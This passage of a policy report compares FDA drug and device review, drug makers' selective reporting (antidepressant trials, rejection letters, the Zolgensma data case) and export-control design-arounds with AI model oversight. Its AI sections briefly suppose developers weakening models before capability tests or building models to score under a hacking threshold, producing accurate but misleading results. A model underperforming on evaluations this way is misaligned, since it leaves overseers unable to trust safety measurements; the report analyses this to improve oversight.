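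This pattern could have other causes, such as early cancers offering fewer scientific leads. Blood cancers provide a test because the FDA has long accepted a surrogate endpoint for them, an early measurement used in place of survival. In leukemia, for example, doctors can use blood counts and bone marrow to tell whether the disease is in remission. Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials than those with lower rates. Blood cancers also had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate.

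Where patients had very little time to live, and a surrogate would therefore save little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have attracted more trials at every level of survival. This is fairly convincing evidence that the wait itself discourages research, though slow-growing blood cancers could still have some scientific advantage of their own. The study also counts trials rather than money, so a huge trial in early-stage patients counts the same as a small one in dying patients.

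A shortage of slow trials isn't necessarily a mistake, because even a very patient funder would prefer research that pays off sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared companies with public funders. A 10-point rise in the survival rate was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, nearly all were publicly funded, although the registry lists no sponsor for about half of all trials. All six cancer-prevention products that the FDA had approved relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

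Budish and colleagues use the comparison with blood cancers to estimate that each additional year before a company can sell a drug reduces research by 7 to 23%. They also estimate that Americans diagnosed with other cancers in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because research on those cancers had to wait longer for results. They value that loss at $89 billion, with a margin of error from $7 billion to $172 billion.

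A surrogate helps patients only if it tracks something they care about. Levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, are higher in men with more extensive prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers PSA won't necessarily lengthen life. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers with similar starting points, which suggests that the blood-cancer surrogates were sound. Still, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* reports that only 12% of blood-cancer trials used overall survival as their main measure, compared with 35% of solid-tumor trials, and describes this as perhaps its most worrying finding.

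### The cost of going first

Reviewers also need time to learn how to judge something new. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 approved high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes. The first device in a code, the pioneer, spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the first device submitted after the pioneer was approved. That delay equals 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer typically has the market to itself.

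Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, each later place in the queue for a given disease added about 2% to the review time. Stern's explanation is that drug trials follow a standard format, while companies and reviewers often don't know what evidence a new kind of device requires until the FDA has reviewed a few.

Stern tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar technology from that of unfamiliar paperwork. Some heart devices received a new product code because of a design change, although the FDA had already approved others that worked in much the same way. The first device in a code still waited about five months longer, and being the first of a broader technology added no measurable delay. The estimate for broader technologies has a margin of error of about 11 months in either direction, so unfamiliar technology could still matter a good deal.

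The FDA's instructions to applicants provide better evidence that paperwork matters. Between 2008 and 2010, the agency published instructions for nine product codes of heart devices, explaining what an application should contain and how reviewers would assess it. Later applicants waited about 40% less time. For drug-coated stents, the average wait fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Only 15 applications came after the instructions, and reviewers had presumably learned something from the earlier devices, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop.

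Companies with less money seem to avoid going first. Among makers of heart devices, Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news report on the research, says that by one measure, private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of the first ones. Delay in FDA review is a plausible reason, but small firms may also lack the money or expertise to invent a new kind of device, regardless of the FDA. Stern's data also omit small firms that tried to go first and gave up.

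*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares established types of device for which the FDA relaxed its review requirements with others for which it did not. Companies developed more and better technology in the types with lighter review, and the increase was largest among smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience. In the latest version of the study, Rogers finds that severe adverse events did not increase, and that they declined for mature technologies and where makers faced greater liability, perhaps because product standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review.

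The main difficulty is that the FDA chose which device types to relax the rules for. It probably chose ones it understood well, so the results may not hold for newer or riskier devices. That is a reason to be wary of *Regulating the Innovators*, a Cato Institute research brief on the study. The brief extends the findings to 2,500 other device types and suggests that patients and companies could be missing out on as much as $55 billion a year.

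Lighter review can also discourage innovation if it mainly helps imitators. *Peltzman Revisited* examines changes in 2017 that made it easier to bring generic drugs to market. It estimates that easier generic entry reduces the incentive to invent new drugs, but that consumers gain more from lower prices than they lose from reduced innovation.

### How much of this applies to AI

Drug and device makers moved toward products that the FDA could judge quickly or had judged before. They were responding to delays of months or years, whereas governments have so far reviewed AI models in weeks. Budish and colleagues estimated that research falls by 7 to 23% for each year of delay. If the effect is proportional, a 30-day delay would reduce research by about 0.6 to 2%.

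But AI models go out of date much faster than drugs. If a developer expects to lead its rivals for six months, a 30-day delay uses up a sixth of that lead, about the same share as in Stern's comparison for devices. The 30 days of government access in the June order need not delay release by 30 days, since a developer can do its own final testing at the same time. An unscheduled interruption, like the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June, is harder to plan around and could affect what companies decide to build more than a scheduled review does.

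The effect may also run in a different direction for AI. Drug makers like a quick, clear test because passing it gets them to market, but a high score on a hacking test brings an AI model under review. A good hacking test therefore gives developers some reason to work on abilities that nobody measures or, if customers don't want hacking skill too much, to build models that are weaker at it.

If governments required proof of safety before release, the cancer findings would become more relevant. Developers would have a reason to favor systems whose safety they could demonstrate in a few days over systems whose harms might emerge only after months of use, such as agents that work unsupervised for long periods. The neglect of slow projects in cancer research probably led to avoidable deaths, but officials might be quite happy to see such AI systems held back. Short tests would still be an imperfect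 surrogate for long-term safety, because a model that passes a two-day test may behave differently over six months.

Stern's findings on published instructions may be the easiest to apply. An agency could tell developers which kinds of tests it wants, how to document them and how long it will take to respond, while keeping secret the score that triggers review. That would remove some of the uncertainty about the process. It would help new entrants most, since companies that have been through several reviews already know roughly what to expect.

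## Audits of what drug makers told regulators and the public

To find out what a company left out of its reports, a researcher needs a fuller record to compare them with. In most industries, nobody outside the company has one, but for American drugs the FDA does. It receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts, and companies must also submit the results, so a company can't easily conceal a trial or change its goal afterwards. When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its reviewers' analyses of those trials, which anyone can compare with the articles in medical journals.

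### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated it under the same title for 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The table shows how many trials of each kind journals presented as positive, presented as not positive, or never published.

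| FDA's verdict | Trials | Positive in journals | Not positive in journals | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative or questionable | 15 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

FDA reviewers judged 51% of the 74 older trials positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 94% of those appeared positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the journals than in the FDA's data, with a range of 11 to 69% for individual drugs. The FDA had all 74 results, but doctors and patients had a distorted picture.

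The 2008 study could not establish whether companies had not submitted their disappointing trials or journal editors had rejected them. Editors are less likely to be responsible for the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, since someone had to write those articles flatteringly before submitting them.

Trials of the newer drugs were reported more transparently. Turner's team counted a trial as transparently reported if the published conclusion agreed with the FDA's. Among trials that the FDA did not consider positive, the share reported transparently rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. The 11% comes from a slightly different count of the older trials than the table uses. The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by about half as much as the older drugs', and the exaggeration disappeared when the team included only the doses that the FDA had clearly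 approved.

The two newer trials in the table that became positive in print did so without anyone inventing a result. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. The company published them in one article, using a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out, and the combined result was significant. The article also gave the separate results, starting on the fifth page of the results section.

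The cause of the improvement is hard to determine. In 2005 journals began to require advance registration of trials, in 2007 Congress required companies to post results, and lawsuits over hidden antidepressant data drew attention to the problem. Four drugs are also a very small sample. All eight trials that lacked transparent reports tested desvenlafaxine or vilazodone, and none tested the two drugs that the FDA approved in 2013. The change could therefore reflect the policies of a few companies. None of the six unpublished trials has a public registry number in the team's list, which fits the idea that registration makes trials harder to hide.

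### Rejection letters and company announcements

The FDA publishes its reviews of drugs it approves. When it turns an application down, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients learned only what the company chose to announce.

In 2015, the medical journal BMJ published a study by Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters it sent companies when it refused to approve their drugs. They compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 separate reasons the letters gave for refusing approval, or 14%. According to PharmaTimes' *Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds* (2015), companies made no announcement about 18% of the letters, and for another 21% the announcement matched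 none of the FDA's reasons.

Companies left out serious objections almost as often as minor ones. Their press releases included 16% of the FDA's reasons concerning effectiveness and 15% of those concerning safety, according to figures from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Those rates are only slightly higher than for the FDA's other reasons. In 32 letters, the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, which can take years. About four in ten companies that received such a demand didn't disclose it.

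Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to begin a review because an application is too incomplete. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such refusals. Companies disclosed 16 of them, and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusing. This is roughly what the disclosure models would predict, because investors often know when the FDA is due to decide on a drug and can guess what silence afterwards means, but they may not know that a company has applied at all.

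In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing rejection letters, but the agency didn't act on the proposal. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the head of an advocacy group, recounts that Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, favored publication but decided against it. Gottlieb said the obstacle was the staff time needed to black out trade secrets, not industry objections.

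The FDA changed course in July 2025 and published more than 200 complete response letters. Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that every letter concerned a drug the agency had later approved, and that most were already public. The more important change came that September, when the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly.

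The FDA has kept that promise unevenly. It stopped posting letters in April 2026 after an unnamed drug maker petitioned against the policy. In June, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's regulations. The agency confirmed the pause in July. Within days it posted 14 more letters, Fierce Biotech reported. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of another pause. But by December 2 the agency had posted two prominent rejections from November, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

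One of these letters went to Summit Therapeutics, whose lung cancer drug the FDA rejected on November 13. Two days later, the company announced that the FDA wanted statistically significant evidence of longer survival, and noted that no approved treatment in the same setting had shown such evidence. Investors could soon read the FDA's own account. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's note to drug companies, warns that shareholders who sue may cite differences between a company's statements and the letter.

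Under the reporting model, companies should now disclose much more because publication makes exposure almost certain. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites the 14% figure to defend the policy, but that figure describes companies that expected their letters to stay secret. Researchers could repeat the 2015 comparison with recent letters. The FDA's pauses would help because companies had less reason to expect publication during them.

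### Missing and suspicious results in the public registry

US law also requires companies and universities to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, whether or not a journal publishes them. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025) explains that the deadline is 12 months after researchers collect the final data on the trial's main outcome, and that a 2016 rule allows fines for missing it.

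In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had posted results by the time of the study. Companies complied more often than universities, and sponsors with many trials complied more often than those with few. According to Turner and colleagues, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines for noncompliance by 2022 but had collected none.

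More recent figures cover particular groups of researchers. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Registries had summary results for 46% of them. If journal articles and conference presentations are included, 58% had reported results within two years and 81% within five. Many of the results that seemed concealed at two years were therefore only delayed.

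US law requires only some trials to report results, so a missing result isn't necessarily illegal. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) found 1,468 overdue trials without results on the site, of which US law clearly covered four. The figure of four was probably too low, because a US court had ruled in February 2020 that the reporting duty also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017. Even so, counting every trial with missing results greatly overstates how often British universities break US law.

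The posted results can also be checked for signs of manipulation. By convention, a drug trial succeeds if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time. If researchers were adjusting disappointing results until they passed, results should cluster just on the passing side of the 5% line. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) found no such cluster in 12,621 results from 4,977 trials. Earlier studies had found such clusters in academic journals, so results in the registry seem less manipulated than those in journals.

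More suspiciously, the share of statistically significant results in company trials rose from 46% in phase II, the middle stage of testing, to 71% in phase III, the last stage before approval. In trials run by universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors, the share was about 35% in both phases. Companies may have hidden failures in phase III, when the most money is at stake. But they also abandon drugs that do badly in phase II, which would raise the phase III success rate without any concealment.

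To separate these explanations, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same disease. They estimated how strongly early results affected a company's decision to continue, and used this to predict how many phase III results would be significant. For the ten largest companies, the share of significant results rose by 21.9 percentage points between phases, and the prediction accounted for all but 3.4 points. For smaller companies, the share rose by 25.8 points, and 18.4 remained unexplained. The smaller companies also had an abrupt jump in the number of phase III results at the 5% significance threshold, which suggests that they never posted some of the results that missed it.

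This evidence is indirect because the prediction assumes that a drug will do about as well in phase III as similar drugs did in phase II. Smaller companies might have run rough early trials followed by much better ones, though that would not explain the jump at the line as easily. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies have more to gain from a misleading result and less reputation to lose if someone exposes them. "Smaller" is a loose term that covers every company outside the top ten by revenue, but the researchers tried 56 ways of drawing that boundary and got similar results.

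### The altered data behind Zolgensma

These studies all cover what companies told the public. Evidence about what they withhold from the FDA comes mostly from individual cases. One of the best documented involves Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. Without treatment, more than 90% of children with the most common form of the disease die or need a ventilator permanently by the age of two. Zolgensma was developed by AveXis, which the Swiss drug maker Novartis bought in 2018. AveXis applied for approval on October 1 of that year. The therapy cost $2.1 million per patient, which made it the most expensive drug in the world.

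AveXis (2019) gave the FDA a detailed account of what went wrong. From about March 2017 to June 2018, its laboratory measured the strength of each batch by giving it to mice with a version of the disease and recording how long they lived. On March 14, 2019, while the application was pending, senior managers learned that an employee had accused two executives of altering data from this test or telling others to do so. The accusation mainly concerned the dates on which some of the mice had died.

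AveXis interviewed the employee on March 26, informed Novartis on March 28 and hired an outside law firm on April 3. It placed the two executives on leave on May 3 because they couldn't credibly explain the changes, and began a formal quality investigation on May 8. The FDA approved Zolgensma on May 24. AveXis told the agency about the altered data on June 28, five weeks after the approval and 15 weeks after the first allegation.

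FDA officials were angry about the delay but didn't think the drug was unsafe. The FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*, from August 6, said that the human trials still supported the drug and that the company might face civil or criminal penalties. According to an internal memo described by Mezher (2019), in *Updated*, AveXis had used one version of the product in its first human trial and another in a later one, and the mouse test was critical evidence that the two were comparable. The memo's author believed that if the FDA had known about the data problems, it would still have approved Zolgensma, but not by its target date of May 31.

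The company gave several explanations. It said it began with a confidential investigation led by outside lawyers because the two executives would have learned of a formal quality investigation and might have interfered with it. The investigators spent more than 2,000 hours comparing handwritten records of individual mice with spreadsheets. They found no effect on patients at any stage. AveXis considered it standard practice to finish a preliminary investigation before reporting to the FDA. Novartis's chief executive, Vasant Narasimhan, denied that the pending approval had affected the timing.

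These reasons explain the silence in March and April better than the silence in May. Once the executives were on leave, the company no longer needed to keep the investigation from them. Dyer (2019), in *Novartis delayed notifying about gene therapy data manipulation until after approval*, reports that Narasimhan said the preliminary investigation had confirmed the allegations by early May. AveXis could have told the FDA during the roughly three weeks before approval that it had found a problem and was still investigating.

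These accounts don't prove that AveXis waited for the approval, but the approval did make reporting much less damaging to the company. Before May 24, a report would have delayed its first sales. Afterwards, the FDA would have had to withdraw an effective treatment from dying children to do the company comparable harm.

The consequences were mild. AveXis dismissed both executives in August 2019, though one continued to deny any wrongdoing. Novartis's shares fell 4% in the hours after the FDA's statement. In September, Novartis promised to report any credible allegation affecting a pending application within five business days (*AveXis data integrity*, 2019). The FDA closed the case on March 31, 2020, after deciding that its inspectors' findings did not justify regulatory action. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis* suggests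 that the company's unusually public 59-page reply helped. Brennan (2020), in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*, warned that other companies might conclude they could win approval first and report altered data later without punishment.

### Why withholding from regulators is harder to measure

Drug companies' withholding from the public is well documented because researchers can compare what the public was told with the FDA's more complete records. Late disclosure is also fairly easy to measure where the law sets a deadline and a website records the date of each report. Withholding from the FDA is harder to detect because a researcher would need a more complete record than the agency's, and usually only the company has one. The antidepressant studies couldn't have detected it because they treated the FDA's files as the truth.

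The FDA reviewed and approved Zolgensma without noticing that the application contained altered data. The agency learned of the problem because an employee spoke up and the company eventually told the agency. If the employee had kept quiet, a researcher comparing the FDA's file with the published articles might have found no discrepancies.

Inspectors, lawsuits and employees bring other cases to light, but these can't establish how often companies deceive the FDA. A small number of known cases could mean that deception is rare or that it is rarely caught. There is some reason to expect companies to deceive the FDA less often than they deceive the public, because the legal penalties for lying to the agency are severe, while an incomplete press release has often brought no penalty. The FDA's decision to take no action over Zolgensma weakens that argument somewhat.

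### Why no equivalent file exists for AI

No government holds a record of AI testing comparable to the FDA's trial files. American developers don't have to submit every evaluation of a dangerous capability. CAISI and UK AISI can use results from their own tests to check a developer's claims, but those results don't show how many tests the developer ran itself or which ones it left out. Outsiders have found gaps in developers' reports mostly by reading the reports closely or through leaks.

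AI tests would also be harder to count than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial needs hospitals and hundreds of patients, and the FDA sees the plan in advance. A few engineers can test a model for hacking ability in an afternoon without telling anyone. They may test dozens of unfinished versions during training, and a company could reasonably argue that most of those results are weak evidence about the product it sells. An agency would have to decide which tests to include before it could identify a missing one.

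The antidepressant studies depended on a list of tests that was fixed before the company saw the results. An equivalent for AI would require developers to register important evaluations before running them and to send the government every result, including those from tests they abandoned partway. Outsiders would also need to see these records eventually. The FDA has had difficulty finding staff to redact trade secrets, and this problem would be worse for AI records that might also explain how to break into a power grid. The records would expose much of the underreporting that nobody can count today. They would still omit any test that a developer never registered, and a developer could weaken its model before testing and report scores that were accurate but misleading.

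## Case histories of products designed around export controls

Companies can also respond to a review by changing the product, openly and legally. Some of the best-documented examples involve export controls, because governments publish many of the limits and sellers publish their products' specifications, so anyone can compare the two.

### Export-grade encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, which an eavesdropper must guess. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has 17 million times as many.

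In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed State Department approval. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes the main way around this requirement. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs faced much lighter controls if they used 40-bit keys. The longer keys used to exchange those secret keys safely were limited to 512 bits. To qualify, a company encrypted test data with a key the State Department chose, then sent back the result. The Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

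Netscape produced two versions of its web browser, which was then the market leader. Foreigners could download the free version, so it used 40-bit keys. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, offered 128-bit keys. Most American users chose the download because it was more convenient, so they got encryption built for export, although no law limited what they could use in the United States. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and American customers who wanted stronger encryption had to install it themselves.

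American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and a second version of a product was expensive to market and support. The Council concluded that the export rules had weakened many products on sale in the United States. By then a 40-bit key was too short to stop an amateur. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A few months later a student at MIT did the same with a single $83,000 machine.

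Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, negotiated a way to export stronger encryption. *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* (Kaufman, 1996) explained how it would work in the international edition of Lotus Notes, the company's email and document program. Notes created a 64-bit key for each document, encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the US government could read them, and attached the result to the document. This left the government with 40 bits to guess and everyone else with 64. Users couldn't simply delete the attachment, because the recipient's copy of Notes wouldn't open a document without it.

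Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said the company had been "desperate enough" to accept a short-term fix because customers no longer considered the product secure, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Lotus described the arrangement publicly, but some customers missed it. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that the country's parliament and tax agency were using Notes, which surprised some officials.

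The US government relaxed the rules in stages. In September 1999, it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Browser makers soon stopped shipping export versions. But many websites and software libraries still supported export-grade encryption so that old browsers could connect. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that few experts worried about this because modern browsers didn't ask for export-grade encryption and hardly any websites were thought to offer it.

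In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. When a browser connects to a secure website, it lists the kinds of encryption it supports. An attacker between the two could change that list into a request for export-grade encryption. A website that still supported this encryption sent back a 512-bit key, and some browsers accepted the key even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could work out the matching private key in several hours and then read or alter the traffic. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). LWN, a technology news site, reported that the NSA's site was among them.

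A related flaw, Logjam, became public later that year. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found that it affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do a week of calculations for that number and then break individual connections in about a minute each. Programmers had built the number into Apache, a popular web server program, in 2005, five years after the export rules stopped requiring such short primes.

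### AI chips

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Sellers needed a license for any chip that reached limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Processing performance was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and its limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992.

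About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 but a slower link to other chips. In 2023 it modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, so a slower link matters, but engineers can partly compensate for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software it had written to make better use of the links.

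In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test and added limits on performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimeters. It also created a lower tier of chips that companies had to tell the government about before selling them to China. Nvidia then designed the H20.

| Rule or chip | Processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB per second) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
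|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 limit | 4,800, with link speed of 600 | No limit | 600 | | |
| 2023 limit, upper tier | 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92 | 5.92 | No limit | | |
| 2023 limit, lower tier | 2,400 with density of 1.6, or 1,600 with density of 3.2 | 1.6 or 3.2 | No limit | | |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
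| H800 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 scored 1.3% below the lower-tier limit of 2,400. Nvidia also made a Chinese version of its best gaming card, the RTX 4090, that scored about 4,700, 2% below the upper limit. Either number would be hard to explain without the rule. The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its link was fast and its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished language model, so the H20 was better at that job than you would expect from its score.

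The H20 stayed under the published limits, but the government still halted its sales in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

In January 2026 the US government went much further and began considering individual applications to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Its processing performance is more than three times the 2023 limit. By May the government had licensed nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026). But in July a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Shipments were small partly because China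 wants to depend less on American technology and imposed import controls of its own.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries under the Chinese system in August. In November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For now, Chinese policy seems to restrict these sales more than the American limits that shaped the H20 do.

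### Satellites without American parts

Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, and the satellites' makers helped to investigate. Congress worried that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Starting in March 1999, it put commercial communications satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. A part covered by ITAR stays covered when a foreign company builds it into something larger. A European company that used one such part therefore needed American permission to launch its satellite from China, and that permission had become very hard to get.

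The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite without the American parts controlled under ITAR and advertised it as "ITAR-free." China began launching these satellites in 2005. The rule depended on where the parts came from, so Alcatel could avoid it without making the satellite less capable. American suppliers lost the sales, while Chinese customers got modern satellites and Chinese launch providers got the launch business. American manufacturers' share of the world market also fell after 1999, but demand for satellites slumped at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to ITAR.

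The satellites were not entirely ITAR-free. Aeroflex, an American maker of radiation-resistant electronics, had decided for itself that ITAR did not cover some of its parts. The State Department disagreed, and Aeroflex accepted an $8 million penalty in 2013. Thales Alenia blamed its American suppliers for misinforming it and gave up the ITAR-free line.

After Congress allowed the change in January 2013, the government moved most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls in November 2014. European companies could then use many American parts more easily, but the United States kept its restrictions on satellite exports to China and on Chinese launches.

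### Secret patents in the Second World War

Chip makers knew the numerical limits and could design products to fit them, but American inventors in the Second World War had no such limits to work from. From 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and could suspend the patent application. Inventors could not appeal the order and could be imprisoned for disobeying it. One official said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether it could be useful to the enemy.

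*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied how these orders affected invention. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of them, covering roughly one application in 25, and lifted most of those still in force together in November 1945. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979.

Gross first looked at which technologies companies patented in after the war. His main comparison covers companies that had patented in a technology before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in it during the war. The larger the share of a company's wartime applications in that technology that became secret, the less likely the company was to patent in it afterwards. Going from almost none to all of them lowered the chance by 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and by 25 points in 1956–60. For companies with fewer than 20 prewar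 patents, the estimated drop in 1946–50 was 67 points. The estimates for larger companies were smaller and could be due to chance.

These companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this because large companies would find it easier to rely on trade secrets, yet small ones reacted more. The companies with the most secret applications may also have moved furthest into military work, and so might have left it anyway when the war ended. The comparison with their prewar patenting reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

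Secrecy also held back other inventors. Gross counted how often later patents cited the secret ones as related work. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, compared with perhaps a few months for one from 1945. Relative to other patents from the same field and year, the secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive any citation than those from 1940. The missing citations were mainly from inventions three or four years later, which suggests that secrecy delayed this work and that the original inventions weren't permanently forgotten. Gross found this effect only for companies without government research contracts.

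The orders seem to have kept inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945. DuPont's product catalogs suggest that secrecy also held back commercial use. About 10% of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in its wartime and early postwar catalogs, but almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

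### Published limits and vague ones

A published limit becomes a design target because a small change to a product can greatly affect where a company can sell it. Suppose a chip sells for $20,000 but can't go to China, while a version 5% slower sells for $19,000 anywhere. A company that knows the limit can give up $1,000 per chip to gain the Chinese market, and it has no reason to slow the chip further.

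When a rule covers only some features of a product, companies can also choose which to weaken, and the cheapest choice is usually the one customers will miss least. Nvidia reduced link speed while the rule allowed it. When the government closed that option, Nvidia reduced processing performance instead and kept the fast link and memory. For Alcatel, the cheapest change was to buy its parts elsewhere. Lotus met the 40-bit limit by giving customers 40 bits of protection against the US government and 64 bits against everyone else.

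The National Research Council observed that companies tend to go "right up to the line" when rules are clear, but that unclear encryption rules made them stay well away from anything officials might reject. One company removed all the encryption features from a product, including those for checking users' identities, which the rules treated much more leniently. The Council thought small companies were especially likely to leave encryption out because they had no legal staff. The small companies in Gross's study had no published limit to follow, and they reacted similarly by leaving the field.

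A secret threshold, like the US one for AI models' hacking ability, may keep companies from designing products to fall just under the limit, but it may also discourage harmless work, such as tools for repairing software. Governments can instead publish a limit and reserve the right to restrict products below it, as happened with the H20. That makes designing to the limit riskier, but also gives companies less reason to trust the limit when planning products. The sudden export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 may have had a similar effect on AI developers.

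### Is designing to the limit evasion?

Some people reasonably see products like the A800 as compliance. A rule that bans the best version of a product implies that a weaker version is acceptable, so it is hard to blame companies for selling one. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's clear test and that buyers couldn't reprogram it to exceed the limit. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training models. If officials had wanted to keep all useful AI chips out of China, they could have written a broader rule.

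The encryption rules are perhaps the best evidence for this view. Kaufman opposed them but acknowledged that they had succeeded by one important measure, since most communications around the world were still unencrypted. The National Research Council agreed that the rules had slowed the spread of encryption, though it thought many people simply weren't interested in security. The 40-bit limit measured how hard a message would be to read, which was what American spies cared about. Companies that designed to the limit gave the government what it wanted, and the harm fell on Americans with weak browsers and on the websites that were still vulnerable in 2015.

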